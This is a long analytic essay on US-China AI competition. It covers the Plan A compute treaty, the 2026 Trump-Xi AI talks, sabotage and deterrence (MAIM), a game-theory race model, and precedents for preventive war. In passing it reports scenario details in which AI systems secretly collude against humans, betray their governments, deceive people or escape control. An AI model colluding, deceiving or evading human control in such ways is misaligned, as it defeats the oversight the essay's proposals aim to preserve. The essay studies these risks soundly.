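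In the scenario, a secret project has less than a 10% chance of success. It could use only the chips that inspectors missed. The summary puts the tracked share at 98.5%, which leaves 1.5% of the world's AI compute. By comparison, DeepCent has 10% in *AI 2027* and still falls behind. Research is public, so a cheating government would also start with few ideas that its rivals lack. The plan also lets many companies and countries approach the frontier, so that government would have to outpace well-equipped competitors who could speed up as soon as they discovered the project.

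Inspectors could track 98.5% of Nvidia's and Huawei's combined production and still miss a lot of chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, the two companies together account for about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Beijing hid two-fifths of Huawei's output, the missing 1.5% would be about 360,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the capacity of the data centre at Horinger. Inspectors would also have to start from a declaration that they couldn't fully check, since nobody outside China knows how much compute it has now.

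Better algorithms are a larger threat to the plan because they let a small stock of chips do the work of a large one, so Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. But if someone published a far more efficient method, both governments would know about it and either could run it on hidden chips. According to the summary, the group also assumes that after about ten years a state could build computing power that others can't track.

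To deter open cheating, the plan puts some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other side's forces. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this arrangement could make a crisis worse. Unlike submarines, data centres can't survive a first strike, so a government that expected to lose its data centres might act first.

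### What each government gains

China gains the most relative to where it starts. It gets access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. The United States gives up much of its lead but avoids a race it could lose to its own AI. Both would also become far richer. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year.

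Both governments survive in the scenario, and the plan asks for no political reform in China. A verified limit keeps either state from becoming powerful enough to overthrow the other. It also delays the kind of AI that betrays the Party in *AI 2027* until researchers know how to make such systems obey. Growth at that pace would give the Party plenty of money to keep officials loyal and citizens content.

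The plan's other aims are harder to reconcile with Party rule. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a decade spent partly on spreading the technology's power widely. The AI Futures Project maintains that power would not concentrate in China's hands by default. Friedman replies that this is true only of power over the global frontier, because AI could concentrate still more power in the Party inside China. If he is right, the Party would have another reason to sign, but the deal would do little to spread power among Chinese people.

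### Whether either government would sign

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger does not settle what each side would get from a deal. The concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections could show whether each side was keeping its promises, but would not make the terms acceptable.

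Friedman also thinks the plan misreads the Party. In its answers to common questions, the AI Futures Project suggests that China's leaders don't yet appreciate the importance of AGI and will change their position when the stakes become clear. He argues that they might understand the stakes and still prefer weaker AI of their own. The Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and it uses AI to manage society. An international regime would expose sensitive research, limit military development and put foreign inspectors in buildings that the Party is used to controlling alone.

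Chinese chip purchases give some support to this argument. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip China can buy with a licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Beijing is turning down better foreign chips during a shortage, access to American technology may be a weaker incentive than Plan A needs. But Bessent was defending American chip policy when he said this, and Chinese buyers may be holding out for a better chip than the H200.

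Some evidence also suggests that Chinese views could change in the way the group expects. *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival is the most authoritative example. MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collects earlier warnings from scientists in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. These scientists advise the state but don't run it, and a government that shared their fears might still not want foreign inspectors.

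Another problem is that Plan A, according to Friedman, gives each country the strengths of both systems of government. China can direct companies and build power stations quickly, but it has little practice in independent auditing or in honest disclosure of military work. The United States has auditors and courts, but its president can't easily command private laboratories, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Plan A also moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although the group's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Taiwan, the Netherlands and the other countries in the chip supply chain would all want something in return for taking part, but the group expects worldwide participation to be "surprisingly easy".

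Even perfect monitoring would not settle who decides what happens next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it details how governments would monitor each other's compute but gives no procedure for making decisions. For example, someone has to judge whether researchers have made enough progress on alignment to end the halt in the mid-2030s. The country that expected to gain more from restarting would have a motive to conclude that they had.

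The group concedes much of this. Its members give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply about a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it in good order for a decade. Because the group expects the deal to break down eventually, it treats slowing AI as a way to let alignment research get ahead first, so even a deal that failed after six years might have been worth making.

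The group also doesn't assume that China becomes friendly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have reason to. Kokotajlo has defended the plan as a minimum standard for politicians' own proposals. This is a fair defence of publishing an unlikely plan, but it doesn't answer Friedman's point about bargaining, because an America that makes only good choices has already accepted losing its lead, which is the hardest thing the plan requires of anyone.

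### Earlier deals between leaders and followers

The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan is the clearest case of a follower refusing a deal. The plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946, would have put every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines onwards, under international control and prevented any country from vetoing the punishment of violators. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones before talks about control.

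Each side wanted the other to go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs without being able to check what the Soviets were building. Truman told Baruch not to give up the weapon until it was certain that nobody else could arm. Stalin had set up a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima and could expect a bomb within years, so he had little reason to accept being permanently behind.

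Arms limits became possible when the Soviet Union was no longer far behind the United States. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles, President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. Moscow rejected the proposal. Formal talks began in 1969, as Soviet numbers were drawing level. SALT I, signed in May 1972, included a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, although the Americans had more bombers and better technology.

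SALT I also shows how the side that is ahead protects its advantage. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile. The United States had begun putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union had yet to test the technology. Both sides checked compliance mainly with satellites, which could be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile. An AI deal that relied on satellites and power bills would have a similar weakness. Inspectors could count data centres from outside, but they would need to go inside, or have monitoring devices there, to know what the chips were training.

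China's own record also suggests that a country that is behind will resist limits. In 1963 it denounced a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a fraud by the existing nuclear powers. It tested its first bomb in October 1964, refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened for signature in 1968, and acceded only in March 1992. Joining didn't require it to give up any weapons, because the treaty recognises any country that had tested before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. But having an arsenal can't fully explain why China joined, since it waited more than 27 years after its first test. By 1992 it also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square, and France was joining the same year. China has still long declined to join American–Russian arms negotiations on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller.

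The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best counterexample. Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. It had wanted a better ratio, but the Americans could easily outbuild it, so it would have been worse off without a treaty. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The United States gave up a building race it could have won because Congress didn't want to pay for it. The treaty lasted until 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

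Japan expected to fall further behind without a deal, while the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 expected to build their own nuclear weapons soon. A trailing country's willingness to negotiate seems to depend more on whether it expects the gap to widen or narrow than on the gap's size. *AI 2027* is plausible in this respect, because the General Secretary makes his offer while American AI is pulling away. In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States has a longer lead, but Beijing might still expect to close it in the 2030s with better chips of its own. Beijing would then have good reason to wait, and a bigger American lead would not make it negotiate.

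Plan A avoids the worst feature of the Baruch Plan, because it would let China catch up instead of freezing it in second place. That shifts the commitment problem to Washington, which would have to trust a stronger China in 2038 to keep promises that a weaker China made in 2030. None of these cases is a close precedent for a leading country accepting that. The United States signed SALT I after it had lost its lead in missile numbers, and the 1922 treaty left Japan weaker than the United States. An American president might still agree in order to avoid a race, as in 1922, but the reason would have to be the danger from AI itself rather than the expense.

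### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Anthropic's Mythos put AI back on the agenda in May. The two governments described the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No AI agreement in the summary of the meeting | Days later, an agreement to hold a dialogue between governments on AI |
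| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | A channel for incidents, use of AI dialogues, joint prevention of misuse |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions | Xi's call for communication on risks and for human control of AI |

China announced the May agreement first, through a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the technology competition.

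The firmest result came in September, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They did so even though Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the outcome more broadly as making good use of AI dialogues and jointly preventing misuse (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

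In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported that he opposed strong regulation of AI and said he wouldn't allow it. The next day Bessent said both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, and that competition for AI supremacy wouldn't affect this agreement.

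The official Chinese account doesn't include that agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. He may have accepted the military principle in private. But when he and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so publicly. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, which makes Beijing's silence more noticeable. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

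Even on Bessent's account, the agreement would let both armies use AI to find targets and plan attacks, as long as a person took part in the decision. The two governments have announced no joint limits on chips, training runs or model capabilities, and no inspector has gained access to a data centre. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

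The roles in Shenzhen loosely resemble those in *AI 2027*, with the Chinese leader asking for control and the American one resisting it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast. But Xi is not known to have offered any concessions, and he gives up little by asking for human control when his companies are behind.

These talks are much closer to what Plan A's critics recommend than to Plan A. Friedman favours crisis hotlines, advance notifications and human control over nuclear decisions, with wider inspections only later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable, but that China's growing investment in safety had made a narrow conversation about extreme risks possible. It cited tests by the Shanghai AI Lab, whose results an Anthropic co-founder found similar to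 his own company's. Governments can share such results without settling who will lead, so the commitment problem is a much smaller obstacle. Trump and Xi will have another chance to define their guardrails in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

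## Whether a China that is behind would sabotage or attack

If China's leaders could neither catch up nor get an acceptable deal, they could still try to hold the United States back by sabotaging American AI projects, cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan, or bombing data centres. The scenarios disagree about whether they would. In *AI 2027*, Beijing repeatedly discusses a war over Taiwan but never starts one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to restrain both countries. Anthropic's *2028* describes no Chinese counter-move to a widening American lead.

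### What each kind of attack would achieve

Sabotage takes the fewest resources and is the easiest to deny. It ranges from covert hacking that spoils a training run to physical damage. But it usually only delays a project. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. The country that is behind also gains nothing unless the delay is very large. In *AI 2027*, the research multipliers for August 2027 are 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for China, so Chinese saboteurs would have to slow OpenBrain by 60% just to stop the gap from growing. A month later, when OpenBrain's multiplier is about 50, they would have to slow it by 80%.

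A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop deliveries from TSMC, which supplies more than 80% of American AI chips in the scenario, but chips already in American data centres would keep running. If the American stock would otherwise double every year, roughly the trend in *AI 2027*, and the attack cut deliveries by 80%, the United States would have 23% less compute than expected after six months, 40% less after one year and 60% less after two.

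A blockade of Taiwan would be hard for Beijing to time well. In *AI 2027*, only six months pass between the first superhuman AI programmer and Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. If China waited until the intelligence explosion was obvious, a blockade would come too late to make much difference. Starting two years earlier would do far more damage, but China would be starting a war over a technology whose importance was still in doubt. China would also lose chips. By the scenario's figures, smuggled and legally imported chips make up almost half of the compute China adds in the year to mid-2026, and TSMC makes most of the best foreign chips.

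Bombing American data centres would be the most dangerous choice, because China would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. It would also be difficult, because OpenBrain's chips are spread across campuses around the country, linked by fibre-optic cable. China's compute is more concentrated, with 60% of it at a single site by August 2027. This centralisation keeps DeepCent competitive but also makes it easier to bomb than OpenBrain. In the scenario, only the Pentagon draws up a plan to strike data centres, as a last resort if America's lead is in danger.

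### Taiwan and cyberwar in *AI 2027*

The scenario mentions possible action against Taiwan twice before the story splits. In mid-2026, Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2, both countries move forces around the island. In August 2027, hawks in Beijing urge action again. None of this leads to a blockade or an invasion, and the scenario doesn't explain why.

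In the "race" ending, a preventive attack by China would make most sense in November 2027, just after Washington rejects the General Secretary's offer of a pause. The scenario describes no such attack and moves on to the arms build-up of 2028. By then, the American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

The "slowdown" ending comes closer to war. In December 2027, after OpenBrain has absorbed its American rivals' chips, China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. It was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss war, a joint project and an international regulator, but the two governments do nothing. By February 2028 China is making vague threats that could include nuclear war. The President decides to race regardless, reasoning that China may not fight and that, if it does, he can probably make a deal before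 the war turns nuclear. His decision succeeds because China's own AI betrays the country before its government carries out the threat.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China holds back even though the story gives it several reasons to fight and hardly any for restraint. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that a real Chinese leadership would hold back, though the prediction may be right.

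Cyberattacks in the scenario never escalate, and China never answers them with force. The US President orders the first attacks in February 2027 to punish the theft of Agent-2, but they do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. In the "slowdown" ending, American hacking slows Chinese research by 25% and later 40%, so three months of work takes four months and then five. China hacks OpenBrain in return, with less effect.

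If a nuclear power can absorb that much damage to its most important project without hitting back harder, as this assumes, sabotage is fairly safe, and a China that was behind would have good reason to try it on a large scale. Otherwise, the American campaign might itself have started a war. Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect better AI eventually to favour defenders over hackers, so a country that was behind and relied on hacking would do best to use it early.

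### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a strategy, which they call MAIM, on sabotage. They argue that a superintelligence project threatens other states because its developers might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, in which case their government may be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage such a project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has reason not to attempt it. They write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

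*Superintelligence Strategy* compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. The comparison is loose, because nuclear deterrence lets a country own weapons and threatens to punish it only for using them, while MAIM threatens a country for trying to build a dangerous AI system, and carrying out the threat is supposed to remove the danger. For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and damage it badly, and they must convince the other government that they would do so.

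Wildeford and Delaney doubt all of this. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. A commenter on their article, apparently one of MAIM's originators, suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. The commenter expects that stage to last for months and expects that foreign governments could detect and disrupt it.

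Companies may cross such a line without anyone agreeing on when it happened. Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi produced no public agreement on which further steps would be too dangerous.

Beijing might at least know what American AI projects were doing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by an American think tank, expects China to follow them closely and doubts that they are secure enough to prevent it. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders correctly conclude in August 2027 that an intelligence explosion is under way. They see the danger in time, as MAIM requires, but launch no major attack. China also loses its last spy at OpenBrain that month, which would make any later attack harder to aim.

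Other critics doubt that an attack could do enough damage. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote an early critique of MAIM, which one of them restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training across many sites or put data centres underground.

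A second commenter under their article replies that today's frontier projects depend on a few data centres with terrible security. Governments that wanted to preserve MAIM could agree to keep their computing power concentrated and unfortified. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities. But under such measures, the leading country would have to leave its most valuable project open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which Washington fortifies its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. The commenter accepts that such a promise could defeat MAIM while making the situation less stable.

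The threat also has to be credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could also mistake a sincere threat for a bluff.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that the stakes would be high enough to make the threat of sabotage believable. A powerful state could not rely on a rival's promise never to use superintelligence against it, so it would treat the rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its existence. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that there would be a monopoly, since China is only about six months behind and could steal the leading model. The second commenter answers that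 a short lag can become a large capability gap once AI research accelerates. The commenter also counts theft as sabotage, because it reduces the leader's advantage. By that definition, the theft of Agent-2 is probably China's most effective sabotage in *AI 2027*.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, argues that MAIM must change to meet the conditions for deterrence. He relates it to an earlier proposal in which countries that had agreed to limit AI would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre outside the agreement. That proposal assumes that outsiders can detect and stop a dangerous level of progress, and that stopping it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM relies on much the same assumptions. But bombs destroy chips and leave the algorithms intact, so even a successful attack would mostly delay the victim until it replaced its hardware. China might have to attack again a year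 or two later, against a better-prepared enemy.

Mueller has since co-written an alternative strategy, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which advises the United States to prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. This might give China less reason to attack, since an attack would be less likely to succeed, but it would also weaken MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable.

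### A game between a leader and a follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a state would rather pause than race. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A state that pauses takes full precautions and avoids this risk. It can still win, so a "pause" in the model is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt.

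The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, but in one large survey, 38% to 51% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

A state receives 1 if it wins safely. If its rival wins safely, it receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. With W at 1, the loser gets nothing. If superintelligence escapes control, both states receive −C. C can be greater than 1, because extinction may be much worse than winning is good. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

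P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Suppose, for example, that China is behind, with Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. (The model doesn't convert Δ into months.) China has a 12% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and a 38% chance if it races while the United States pauses. If the United States pauses, China's expected payoffs are as follows.

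| China's choice | Payoff if C = 2 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Race | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With C at 2, for example, racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.21. China races in that case and pauses when C is 4. It pauses only if C is at least about 3.6, meaning its leaders think losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The United States would pause once C passed only about 1.4, even if China raced, because it would probably win anyway and would rather win safely.

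Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In this example, both countries race when C is below 1.4 (Preemption), the leader pauses and the follower races when C is between 1.4 and 3.6 (Subversion), and both pause when C is above 3.6 (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Trust, appears when the gap is smaller. With Δ at 0.1 and C between 2.8 and 4.3, each country would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race otherwise.

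The results are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers China's threshold from 3.6 to 1.6, because racing then adds less to its chance of winning. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5% raises the threshold to 5.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible. But their evidence is mostly open letters, American polls and Western government initiatives, so it shows little about how China's leaders would set C.

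This model doesn't include sabotage or attack as choices, but its results suggest when a follower might want them. If C stays at 2 for China, and American leaders see no danger and race, China can expect −0.20 from racing and −0.26 from pausing. Both are worse than the 0 it would get from losing to a safe American project. A government facing two bad choices would look for a third, and slowing the leader down might be worth a considerable risk. Estimating how much risk would require adding to the model the cost of a war and an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence.

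### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. By that reasoning, the United States would be the more likely attacker if it reached AGI first.

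It is plausible that the country ahead would be more likely to attack than the one behind, because a government that already has AGI knows its value and may have better weapons, while a follower would have to decide on war based on a forecast. In *AI 2027*, the only plan for bombing data centres is an American one to protect the US lead. For China's leaders, getting close to the United States could therefore be as dangerous as falling behind.

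Rendall and colleagues agree that there are good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. One is politicians' disbelief in superintelligence, and another is that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

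These two views are compatible, because an attack can be improbable overall and still be a serious danger in the situation that *AI 2027* describes. Before attacking, China's leaders would have to see that an American intelligence explosion had begun, believe that it would decide the balance of power, expect an attack to stop it, and accept the probable consequences. As an illustration, if each of these four steps had a 50% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of an attack would be about 6%. If a visible explosion made the first two steps certain, it would rise to 25%.

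China's leaders might not draw the right conclusion even from good intelligence. IAPS notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on other kinds of AI while American language models get further ahead, and its leaders might not feel threatened until it was too late for an attack to help.

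War could also start without a decision to stop American AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

A weaker state that was losing ground might also let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. China would lose far less by doing this than by attacking, and it might make its threat to retaliate more believable, but it would raise the risk of a launch by mistake. Xi agreed with Biden in 2024 that humans should control nuclear decisions, which makes this less likely, though he might not keep to that agreement after an American breakthrough.

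People who argue for a large American lead tend to ignore these dangers. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack. He then expected the United States either to intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or to disarm and overthrow the regime with acceptable losses. Anthropic's first scenario has a similar gap, because China never responds to the widening American lead with a threat or an attack.

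Anthropic describes a long contest rather than a sudden explosion, which makes a desperate attack less likely. But losing Taiwan's factories would hurt the United States most in a long contest over computing power. Under the earlier assumptions, two years of disruption would leave American companies with 60% less compute than they had expected, enough to threaten the advantage Anthropic wants to protect.

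## What states have done when a rival was about to overtake them

Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The great-power wars of this kind all began before nuclear weapons existed. Since 1945, governments have repeatedly discussed attacking a rival to stop it from getting or improving nuclear weapons, and have usually decided against it.

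### When decline leads to war

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a great war is one that is militarily dominant but declining. A rising state does better to wait, because it can fight later with better odds and fewer losses, while a state that expects to weaken has reason to fight sooner. He argues that a declining power brought on each of the seven major wars he examines from before 1900, and that German leaders started both world wars only once they saw Germany declining. Many historians would dispute this for the Second World War, which owed much to Hitler's own aims.

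When there are several great powers, Copeland expects a declining one to attack only if it has clear military superiority. When there are only two, the declining one may attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. War becomes more likely when leaders believe that the decline will be deep and unavoidable.

Jack Levy's article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) treats decline as a motive that may or may not lead to war. Whether leaders choose to fight now rather than later depends on how far they expect their state to decline, how likely they think a later war is, whether they think they can win today and how much risk they will accept.

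If the United States and China are the only two powers that matter in AI, Copeland's theory allows for an attack by a weaker China. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that an American lead was both very valuable and impossible to close. In late 2026 they had little reason to believe they couldn't catch up, since Chinese models were only months behind and China expected to make better chips in the 2030s. An intelligence explosion could change both beliefs within months.

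Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is the most worrying precedent, because Japan was the weaker side and was reacting to an embargo. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer. American shipyards were also building a fleet that Japan could never match. Japan decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering, although many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war. American chip controls put less pressure on China, because chips last for years while oil is used up, and because China makes some chips itself. Japan also didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation.

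### How often states have attacked nuclear programmes

The best counts of preventive attacks on a dangerous technology concern nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack only if it was meant to delay the country's development of nuclear weapons.

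The list, extended to 2007, contains 16 attacks, most of them in wars already under way. The Allies raided a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear programme. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They evidently didn't class the American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as peacetime attacks, so the count depends partly on the definition of peacetime.

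Countries were more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict or the target had an authoritarian government. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies also considered or built the bomb. He adds that differing foreign-policy interests also matter, but many practical considerations, such as the chance of success, had no statistically significant effect.

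By these predictors, a Chinese attack on the United States is more likely because the two countries fought each other in Korea, but less likely because the United States is a democracy. An earlier version of the study, by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), also found that fear of retaliation did not deter attackers. That finding can't be applied to an attack on the United States, because none of the targets in the data could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

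States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes covertly more often than they have bombed them. *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig 2024) records preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023. Assassination was the most frequent method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks, and the number of attacks has risen over time. Other governments mostly did no more than condemn the attacks verbally, and their response depended on whether the target complained. A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI would therefore find more precedents for covert attacks, such as sabotage or killing researchers, than for missile strikes.

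### American plans against Moscow and Beijing

Calls for preventive war against the Soviet Union grew louder in Washington after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In the spring of 1950, NSC-68, a major policy paper, rejected a first strike on the grounds that bombing would not make Moscow surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. That August, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and Truman's administration disowned the speech. President Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war privately in 1953, but his official policy soon ruled it out.

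The United States had an even larger advantage in 1961. The American Prospect (1994) reports that a 1961 American intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all on low alert at one test site. The United States had 185 such missiles and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. President Kennedy did not attack, although he was unlikely to have a better chance of success later.

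Kennedy thought more seriously about attacking China, which did not yet have the bomb. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs the planning from declassified documents. Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. One of his officials recalled him thinking aloud about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were "only" a couple of them. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) published a diary entry that mentions such a "drop" in describing a White House meeting in June 1963. The government's official documentary history had left the passage out.

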